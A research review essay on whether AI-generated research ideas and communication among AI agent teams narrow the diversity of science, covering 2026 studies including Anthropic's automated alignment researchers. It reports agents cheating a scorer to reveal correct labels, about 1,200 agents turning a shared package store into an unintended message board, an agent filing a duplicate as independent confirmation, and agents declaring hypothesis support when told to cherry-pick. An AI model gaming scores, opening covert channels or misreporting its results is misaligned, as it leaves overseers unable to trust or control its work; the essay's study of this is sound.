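To compare ideas, Tang and Yang used another model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They calculated the cosine distance between lists, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between two AI proposals and 0.599 between two human papers, so the AI proposals were 7.5% closer together by this measure. The gap appeared in every field except mathematics.

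The AI proposals also stayed closer to their source papers than human work did. On average, they were 0.322 from the midpoint of the five papers the agent had received, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five were 0.410 away. This difference also held in mathematics.

Both comparisons may exaggerate the difference. The agents started from all five papers, but a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited even one of them, perhaps in passing, so the human follow-ups could be about quite different subjects. In the comparison of breadth, a few models wrote all the proposals in a few set formats, while many thousands of people wrote the papers. Similar wording could make the proposals' ideas look more alike than they are.

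Access to the literature helped agents move away from their starting point. Agents that could not search stayed closest to it, at a distance of 0.265, while agents required to propose unprecedented ideas reached 0.382. But the latter group's proposals were the most alike, with an average distance of 0.541 between them. An agent can therefore move far from its starting papers and still end up near other agents.

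The results for GPT-5.4 show how a source of ideas that is good for one person could narrow a field. Its proposals had the smallest range of the five models (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers), but they were the only ones that resembled papers with about as many citations as later human work. Citations to similar papers are a weak guide to an idea's promise, since their correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155 among human papers.

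Xu and colleagues also found less variety with a stronger model. When they replaced Haiku with Sonnet, a more capable Anthropic model, the average similarity between different researchers' suggestions rose from 0.303 to 0.319. They suggest that a stronger model may tend toward polished ideas on common themes. Two comparisons can't establish a trend, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the models compared.

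Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on work done at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) introduced in *We tried to automate Epoch*, include graphic design and planning research projects. They test how well a model does a particular job, not whether it gives many users the same idea. To measure the second, Epoch would have to give a model the same kind of request from many different researchers and compare the answers.

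### Varied methods for familiar questions

AI agents may narrow the choice of questions more than the choice of methods. In Tang and Yang's study, only 10.5% of the AI proposals had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. New questions were especially rare in engineering, computer science and the natural sciences. Many human papers also apply a new method to an old question, so these figures alone don't show that AI differs from human researchers.

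In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the methods AI agents use to answer a fixed question. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already tested on the same data. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each did the analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

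Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched human teams in the variety of methods used and Claude Code exceeded them. Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models, Codex fitted 359, and 20 randomly chosen human teams fitted 342. Neither agent settled on one standard analysis, and the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

That conclusion relies partly on the number of models, and fifty models can be very similar. Alizadeh and colleagues also recorded 174 choices behind each model, such as which countries to include. For each pair of models, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices both made divided by the number at least one made. If one model makes choices A, B and C and another makes B, C and D, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

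| Pairs of statistical models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |

By this measure, Claude Code was as varied as the human teams, and Codex was much less varied. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled people, although they came from rival companies. For example, Claude Code used only the 13 countries of an earlier study in half its runs, and Codex did so in 30%, compared with 25% of the human teams. Both agents included Eastern Europe less often than the human teams did. Researchers who use different companies' products may therefore share some blind spots.

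The similarity scores combine pairs from the same run with pairs from different runs. An agent might try 50 different methods in each run but choose the same 50 for every user, so there would be variety within a run but more users would add none. Scores based only on pairs from different runs would be a better guide to how similar separate researchers' work would become.

Varied methods also don't guarantee independent conclusions. In another test, the prompt told the agents to select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex's count rose from three to five. Telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration view had much less effect, raising the count from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex.

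Researchers who use the same AI tool and hope for the same result could therefore reach the same conclusion through quite different analyses. Readers might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, which would be a serious problem in alignment if the conclusion was that a new model is safe.

### Has science already narrowed?

None of these experiments shows what has happened to science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

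To find the papers that used AI, they trained two versions of BERT, an older language model, on examples from AI journals and conferences, one to read titles and the other to read abstracts. Together, the models identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Measured against experts' labels, the models had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms. The models could miss papers whose titles and abstracts didn't mention AI.

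Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantages in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI was the cause. A scientist with more money or better colleagues may both adopt AI sooner and publish more.

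Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on related topics are close together. For a batch of *n* papers at points *p*₁ to *pₙ*, they found the midpoint *c* and took the distance to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖.

The median range was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. AI papers had a smaller range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They were also less evenly spread over topics.

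Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science, but it is a difference between two sets of papers, not a fall over time. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so they could cluster on a few topics while science as a whole kept its full range. Most techniques suit some topics better than others. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, would probably also cover fewer topics than the rest. A comparison with other new techniques would show whether AI is unusual.

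The clustering seems to come from the availability of data rather than from AI suggesting the same topics to different researchers. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier impact. Hao and colleagues also counted older machine learning methods as AI. Support vector machines, which sort data into categories and can't suggest what to study, were among the most common. The study therefore shows how a common tool could draw researchers who don't know each other to the same topics, but it is weak evidence about the effects of advice from language models. It also leaves out mathematics and computer science, the field closest to alignment.

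Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other 22% less when that earlier work used AI. They describe "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular topic but take little notice of one another. If that is right, AI could bring the drawbacks of both dense and sparse connectivity, since researchers would choose similar topics and also unknowingly repeat each other's work.

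A widely useful tool could produce the same drop without any crowding. Biologists who study unrelated proteins may all cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, but have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that grew out of a typical AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range than those that grew out of a typical non-AI paper.

The direct evidence that researchers unknowingly repeat each other's work is also open to doubt. Among 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same work, the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 77% closer in topic than the closest pairs that did. But pairs that didn't cite each other were more than ten times as common, so the closest of them would be closer by chance alone.

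Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how the similarity between papers changed over time. They used the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including papers in computer science and mathematics. They counted how often each scientific term appeared in each paper, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers. This distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. The average distance would fall if a field's researchers were converging on the same topics.

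| Field | Yearly change up to 2022 (thousandths) | Yearly change after 2022 (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Topic diversity barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and slowed slightly afterwards. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. Language models may have narrowed computer science research more because researchers study them than because researchers take advice from them.

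The health and life sciences at first seemed to show the opposite, with a decline that became much steeper after 2022. Most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases found in standard passages that journals had begun to require, such as licence notices and statements of authors' roles. The figures in the table include this correction. The remaining declines are still more than three times as fast as before 2022, but the change isn't statistically significant. They suspect that it reflects standard phrases they missed. With only three years of data after 2022, their test could miss a real effect.

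An average over random pairs of papers is insensitive to convergence within a specialty. If a field had a hundred equal subfields, only 1% of random pairs would come from the same subfield. If papers within every subfield then became 10% more alike, the field's average would fall by about 0.001, roughly half the typical annual decline in computer science before 2022. Alignment researchers could therefore converge strongly on one approach without visibly changing the figure for computer science.

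Of 14,484 common words in papers, 1,066 became more or less frequent after 2022 in ways that suggest AI-assisted writing, including "delve", whose use rose and then fell. Papers can therefore sound more alike while their topics stay as varied as before.

Bekkerman and colleagues' results are compatible with Hao and colleagues', because papers that use AI can have a narrow range without changing the average for all papers. Neither study recorded whether a researcher had taken a topic from a language model. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that AI advice had substantially narrowed science by 2025, but they can't rule out convergence within small fields.

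### Giving different researchers different ideas

A simple remedy would be for researchers to use different models. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between proposals from two different models was 0.570, compared with 0.554 for AI overall and 0.599 for humans. Using different models therefore closes a little more than a third of the gap between AI and humans, but the models still have a lot in common.

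Xu and colleagues propose coordinating the suggestions instead. Their system, DivAlign, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a researcher's biography and up to 15 publications. It summarizes the person's past work, the tools and data they have built, and the problems they have left open.
2. The model suggests five projects for that person.
3. It scores each project from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature, and would learn something new. The average of the three scores is the project's fit, *A*.
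4. The system picks one project for each researcher, choosing the highest value of *A* − 0.2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the project's similarity to the closest project that someone else has already received.

Suppose a researcher's best-fitting project has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to a colleague's project, which gives it a value of 0.66. Another project has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.50, which gives it a value of 0.68. The system picks the second project, and the researcher loses only 0.02 in fit.

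The personal scores matter because researchers can't simply swap ideas. In the pilot study, projects had an average fit of 0.765 for the people they were meant for and 0.594 for everyone else.

Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on profiles of 95 AI researchers in five subfields. When a model suggested one project per researcher using only biographies and publication titles, a typical project had a similarity of 0.704 to the most similar other project. Using detailed profiles alone made almost no difference (0.706). Choosing the best of five projects for each researcher reduced the figure to 0.663. Then taking other researchers' projects into account reduced it to 0.608, while average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of five projects without knowing which method had produced them, and more often preferred DivAlign's sets for breadth, distinctness and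 quality.

The evidence that the projects still suited their recipients is weaker, because only language models, not the human judges, scored fit. The test also ended once the projects were suggested, so it can't show whether the 95 researchers would have wanted them or succeeded at them. And since one model wrote every candidate, DivAlign can only spread people across ideas which that model can produce.

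DivAlign also needs someone who can see which ideas everyone else has received. A person who asks a chatbot for ideas in private doesn't get this coordination. A funder or a training programme such as MATS could provide it, because it already knows which projects its researchers are pursuing. This would be one way to carry out Wu and O'Connor's proposal that funders coordinate who works on what, and it would not require researchers to have fewer contacts.

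## Communication within teams of AI research agents

Contact between researchers is much easier to study among AI agents than among people. In a human field, well-connected researchers also differ from the rest in skill, funding and choice of problem. With AI agents, an experimenter can give identical agents the same task and budget, let the members of some teams read each other's work, keep the members of other teams apart, and repeat the comparison dozens of times. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that raises the density of links among the same ten agents in steps from 0 (no links) to 1 (all 90 possible links). Each pair of agents has two possible links because A can see B's work without B seeing A's.

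*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* repeats Mason and Watts's map-search experiment on the same eight networks, replacing the people with 16 copies of an open language model. Without special instructions, the agents made 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses at the exact centre of the map, and the choice of network made no clear difference. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised average scores by 9.4 points out of 100. With that instruction, groups in the network with the shortest paths scored about two points more than groups in the one with the longest. The correlation between agents that share a model, seen here in their identical first guesses, affected scores more than the network did.

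The agents also copied more than people did. Those that started at random guessed close to a neighbour's previous guess 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. Agent teams may therefore converge faster than human groups, so an effect measured in agents may not be the same size in people.

### When nine agents act like three

If each of *k* independent agents has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For nine agents with a 10% chance each, that is 61%. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if communication makes the *k* agents behave like only *g* independent groups, whose members all repeat the same search. The chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵍ. If the nine agents act like three groups, it is 27%. To bring it back to 61%, sharing would have to raise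 each group's chance from 10% to 27%.

Sharing can more than make up for it when a task has several steps and agents can tell when they have completed one. Suppose agent A would need one hour for the first step and nine for the second, while agent B would need eight and two. Working apart, each finishes after ten hours. If B takes over A's result after the first hour, they finish after three. In general, if agent *i* needs time *Xᵢⱼ* for step *j*, the finishing times are

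apart: minᵢ Σⱼ *Xᵢⱼ*  sharing: Σⱼ minᵢ *Xᵢⱼ*.

A team of agents can work quickly if a different member is quick at each step, whereas agents working in isolation need one agent that is quick at every step.

An example can show how sharing results both speeds up research and narrows it, assuming, as Park and colleagues do, that a search is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Suppose a task has ten steps and each takes one agent a day on average. The fastest of nine isolated agents then finishes after about 5.9 days. Nine agents that share each completed step but still search independently need 1.1 days. If sharing narrows their search so much that they act like only three independent agents, they need 3.3 days, which is still much faster than isolation. On a task with only one step, however, the agents with the narrowed search need a third of a day, while nine isolated agents need a ninth.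 Sharing is therefore worthwhile on long tasks with reliable checkpoints even if it narrows the search, but on tasks without them the narrowing only slows the agents down. The example assumes that passing on a result takes no time and that the check on each step is never wrong.

### Teams that built on each other's results

Park and colleagues compared teams with isolated agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five that could exchange messages and files solved 8.0% of games, while five isolated agents solved 2.2% between them. It would have taken 33 isolated agents to match a team. On one game, all 64 agents working alone failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

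The team's successes came from only four of the 25 games, and newer models now solve such games easily. The team also used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as five isolated agents. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's move allowance to a fifth on two of the games, the team did worse than one agent with the same total allowance, so agents need enough time alone to find something worth sharing.

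The comparison also changed more than the links between agents. Park and colleagues told team members to claim different approaches, to adopt a colleague's approach only after it produced a clearly better result, and to keep at least one variation of their own. The gains are therefore evidence for communication combined with rules against herding, and access to everyone's work alone might have produced smaller gains.

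Records from another task, packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible box, show how ideas moved between agents. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the written description, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to work. A third also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 agents working alone.

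In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared their past attempts, notes and reusable code. One task was to make a short program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Of 596 attempts, 36% built on another agent's work. Of these, 17% set a new record, compared with 9% of all attempts, which implies a rate of about 5% for the rest.

That gap exaggerates the value of borrowing, because agents presumably borrow the best available version and then need only a small improvement to beat the current record. Qu and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing four linked agents with the best of four isolated runs, and the linked agents did better on all three tasks. The linked agents' strategies still differed, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43 between two agents' strategy keywords on the cycle-saving task.

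Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, removed links between agents in a team that already worked well. The nine agents propose experiments, criticize each other's proposals, record failures and regroup when progress stalls. One task was to improve the training of a small language model, scored in bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better. From a starting score of 0.998, the full team reached 0.9777 and isolated agents reached 0.9833, so the isolated agents achieved about 70% of the team's improvement. Both versions had the same total computing power, but they may not have completed the same number of experiments.

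Sharing results was not enough on that task, since agents that shared everything but had to stay in teams fixed in advance also scored 0.9833. The benefit of communication varied widely between tasks. On a task of predicting whether drugs block a heart channel, isolated agents scored 0.853 (higher is better), close to the full team's 0.867 and above every version with only part of the communication system removed. On a third task, about signals between cells, isolation lowered the score from 0.924 to 0.435.

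Shared notes don't always prevent repeated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a CORAL run in which two agents built the same two software features twice within 13 minutes. They could see each other's finished attempts but not reliably what the other was about to try. In the second case, one agent had announced its plan, but the announcement could help only if the other reread the right note. One agent filed a duplicate result as an independent confirmation.

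### Teams that converged

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from a task with no score. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic in AI research and then write a proposal. For every setting, they ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. A program first calculates the similarity of every pair among *n* proposals. The score is

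exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*),

where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by *n*. Ten identical proposals score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. Five copies of one idea and five of an unrelated one score 2, while nine copies of one and a single copy of the other score only 1.4, because the set is less even. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, the Vendi score agreed with them 87% of the time.

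Chen and colleagues compared three ways of communicating:

- In a standard discussion, agents took turns and read everything said so far.
- In the nominal group technique, a method from human management, agents first wrote down ideas without seeing anyone else's.
- In subgroups, agents talked only within small groups, whose membership changed at random each round.

Blind writing produced the most varied ideas at the start. Subgroups recovered variety midway through, and their members still criticized each other the most in the later rounds. Increasing group size from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

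The agents' assigned roles had a larger effect. Groups of early-career researchers without a leader had a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields, who should have had the most ideas to combine, scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader converged about as strongly as the experts. But in a discussion among equals, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing juniors, so seniority alone did not cause the convergence. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows a group's ideas when it comes with a hierarchy or a fixed division of roles.

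Individual discussions nevertheless became more varied as they went on. The narrowing occurred across discussions, as separate groups arrived at similar proposals. Those groups had no contact with each other, so part of the similarity probably comes from their agents sharing the same underlying model.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment can't show whether the lost ideas were any good. DeepSeek-V3 rated the expert groups highest for quality (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88 for the juniors), but it also wrote most of the proposals, and its ratings may be biased toward conventional ideas.

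### How far feedback explains the disagreement

The positive results come mostly from tasks where a program scores each attempt, and the clearest narrowing comes from open-ended idea generation. Park and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks, complicate this division. A program grades the finished work, but agents often have no reliable way to check a partial solution. Single agents solved 52.5% of tasks, two isolated agents solved 62.4% between them, and two communicating agents solved 60.7%. The small difference between the pairs comes from a handful of runs, and it favours isolation partly because the isolated agents could submit two answers and the team only one. The results still show no gain from communication. For communication to help, agents therefore need feedback while they work as well as an automatic grade at the end.

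Communication may worsen the results of teams whose agents are varied, even when they can see scores for their work. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams 11 optimization tasks with scores that agents could see during the search. Some teams consisted of copies of one model, and others combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly in a single round. Compared with working independently, both debate and passing a solution from one agent to the next improved the results of same-model teams but worsened those of mixed teams.

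Copies of one model tend to start from similar solutions, so they have little variety to lose and can gain from refining each other's work. When different models share work, they may lose the variety that made combining them useful. But most of the measured benefit of combining models came from one task, so this explanation needs testing on more problems.

Criticism helped when a fault was easy to find. In one task, agents chose items to pack under a weight limit, and a critic could see that a pack was too heavy and remove something. Mixed-model teams that debated reached a valid answer in all ten runs, while same-model teams did so in two. In another task, agents looked for sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced, where a fault is hard to spot. The mixed-model teams failed in all ten runs, and the same-model teams succeeded in six.

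| Study | Task | Could agents score their progress? | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Games, packing | Yes | Better results, given enough budget |
| Park and colleagues | Practical computing tasks | Only in part | No gain over isolated agents |
| Qu and colleagues | Program optimization | Yes | Better results |
| Gao and colleagues | Training models | Yes | Better results, by very different amounts |
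| Ann and colleagues | Mathematical optimization | Yes | Better for same-model teams, worse for mixed ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Research proposals | No | Less variety in standard discussions than with blind writing |

The studies also measured different outcomes. Most of those with scored tasks measured how good the best solution was, while Chen and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were. A team can find a better solution while becoming more uniform, as the example with ten steps shows, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

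In alignment, the evidence that sharing helps applies best to problems with an automatic score, such as the one in Anthropic's first experiments with automated researchers. Sharing on fuzzy questions could make the nine agents less independent without giving them anything reliable to build on.

### Asking one colleague at a time

Agents can share less without working in isolation. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), three agents work separately on the same task, and an agent that lacks information can write a question. A small model decides whether the question is worth asking. If it is, a search program finds the agent whose records best match the question, and only that agent answers.

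The small model learned from direct measurements of a link's value. The researchers paused a team when an agent asked a question, then continued from that point many times, sometimes allowing the question and sometimes refusing it. They trained the model to approve questions that led to a better team result, or to the same result with fewer tokens. Nobody could measure the value of a conversation between two human scientists this way, because the scientists can't return to the moment before it and continue without it.

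On AppWorld, a test of tasks involving several phone and computer applications, teams with this system completed 62.8% of tasks, compared with 53.9% for isolated agents, 54.7% for agents that shared findings at regular intervals, and 56.7% for agents whose every question was approved. When approved questions went to a random colleague, teams completed 58.3%, so choosing whom to ask also mattered. Agents using the system consulted at least as varied a set of resources as isolated agents did.

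The agents couldn't see the tests' automatic scores while working, so the result suggests that communication can help without constant feedback if agents exchange particular facts instead of whole solutions. However, the tasks have definite answers and are much simpler than research. Results also varied a good deal between repetitions, and the gain on a shopping test was only three percentage points. With teams of nine, the share of successful shopping tasks fell from 46.0% to 44.5%.

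### Institutions for thousands of agents

Larger populations may need rules about who works on what as well as who talks to whom. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes organizing agents much as human scientists are organized. A human announces a topic and a budget of computing power, and lead agents in separate labs decide whether to propose a project. Three AI judges independently score each proposal, one for its method, one for efficient use of the budget and one for boldness. The best proposals receive grants.

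Several of the rules aim to keep approaches distinct. Some lead agents are told to avoid what others are doing, some extend promising work, and some try to refute published results. Those trying to refute results never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Labs read each other's results at occasional conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before learning which one is ahead. Asaria and colleagues base this partly on Zollman's model of early agreement.

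One society of AI research agents had about 10,000 agents, a few hundred of them lead agents. Its first assignment was to improve the early training of language models, with no method specified. One of its labs reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power by enlarging a small trained model instead of starting from nothing. Labs that had never exchanged a message tested a central claim behind this result and disagreed. If everyone had worked together, the field might have missed this disagreement.

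The society did not stay diverse in every respect. The labs' work converged on enlarging small models, although the assignment named no method, and the human in charge wrote later calls around their papers. This convergence may have been a sensible response to a good idea, or the early agreement that the rules were meant to prevent. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with an unorganized or centrally planned population given the same computing power. They cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

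Keeping agents apart was also difficult. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, which their operators had not intended. If two labs that share computers agree, a reader has to check that they did not report the same experiment.

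## Automated researchers on alignment problems

Anthropic has published two experiments, one in April 2026 and one in August, in which teams of AI agents did alignment research. Each agent, called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposed, ran and analysed experiments by itself. The agents shared their findings on a forum. A program scored their methods, as in most tasks where communication has helped agent teams.

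### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task they are teaching. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues used a small language model in place of the people. It labelled examples, often wrongly, and a model eight times its size learned from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the larger model outperform the smaller one.

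The score for each method was its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*student* − *teacher*)/(*ceiling* − *teacher*),

where the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25, and one that is right 79% of the time has a PGR of 0.95.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people only tuned known ones.

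The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some cheated outright, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they had not foreseen any of these tricks.

Results on new tasks are therefore a better guide to the methods' value. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code. The score on code was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

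Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, and its performance rose by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report says it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the larger model's own preferences too crudely.

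### Different starting directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, they suggested that one use interpretability tools and that another consider giving some training examples more weight. The agents could change direction based on their results. A second team of nine had no assigned directions.

The team without directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept trying different kinds of methods. The team without directions progressed more slowly and finished with a PGR just under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline.

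To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training, data filtering or combining several models. They then calculated the idea entropy of the team at each moment:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working on family *i*. The result is in bits. It is 0 when all the agents use one family and rises as they spread out more evenly.

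If nine agents work on nine different families, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six agents work on one family and the other three on one family each, the entropy is

(6/9) × log₂(9/6) + 3 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 = 0.39 + 1.06 = 1.45 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy. In this example, that number falls from 9 to 2.7, although the team still uses four families.

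Entropy is harder to interpret when teams shrink. The entropy of five agents' work can't exceed 2.32 bits, however varied it is, and Wen and colleagues kept measuring until fewer than five agents were left. A late fall in entropy may therefore partly reflect agents dropping out. The directed team's high entropy at the start is unsurprising, since the researchers had just sent its members in different directions. The more important result is that the variety lasted even though all nine agents could read on the forum which methods were ahead.

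This comparison is the most useful in either experiment for the dispute about connectivity, because it suggests a way to keep a group varied without cutting the links between its members. But it covers only two teams, so luck could explain much of the difference.

Notes from the experiment's development also support open sharing. Wen and colleagues tried letting agents search a database of findings, and also tried copying every finding into each agent's own workspace. Copying worked best, apparently because agents came across results they would not have known to search for. These observations come from small development runs, not a controlled comparison.

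Directions seem to work less well when they are too specific. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of detailed research ideas in advance, and the agents who used them did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and an agent that had committed to one kept using computing power on it after the first bad results. The pool was also not very varied, with many ideas based on self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this.

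A program could instead force a team to explore by directing more effort to neglected methods. Wen and colleagues doubt that this is the best approach, because such a program uses only the final score. If a method fails because of one bad setting, the program may drop the whole line of work, while an agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and try again. Better diagnosis of failures could therefore keep a team from giving up on a good method too early, a mistake that sparse networks help prevent in Zollman's simulations.

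### Ten failures with public benchmarks

The August experiment was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (later retitled), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the survey and spent up to 48 hours training a small open model to behave better. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU. After every attempt, the agent posted its score and code to a forum with a leaderboard, and reread the leaderboard before the next one.

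The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. On a single benchmark, this is

(*score* − *baseline*)/(1 − *baseline*),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The team's score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. A method also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact.

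The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a much larger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The result is more encouraging than the null result from April, but both figures come from the same kind of automated audit that the agent had spent 60 hours optimizing against, and Anthropic's own training had broader aims.

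### What happened without the forum

To test the forum's value, Chen and colleagues removed it from a team working on sycophancy. The five agents could no longer see each other's results, and the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

This would be a large effect if it were reliable, but each figure comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated a run under the same conditions, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure. In another of their tests, agents that kept the survey but lost internet access scored 29.4%, about six points above the normal team. Losing the internet is unlikely to help that much, so the six points that the team lost with the forum could also be chance.

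The comparison also covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether agents without a forum tried a wider range of methods. If they did, that would be the clearest evidence that sharing made the other agents' methods more alike.

### How similar the methods became

The agents converged strongly on similar methods for most of the ten failures. In the sycophancy experiments, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

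These categories are broad and hide some variety. In the main sycophancy run, for example, 74% of methods also used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity. Agents could also move together away from a method they had agreed on. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they mostly began with ordinary training on good examples, then switched to preference optimization when it worked better.

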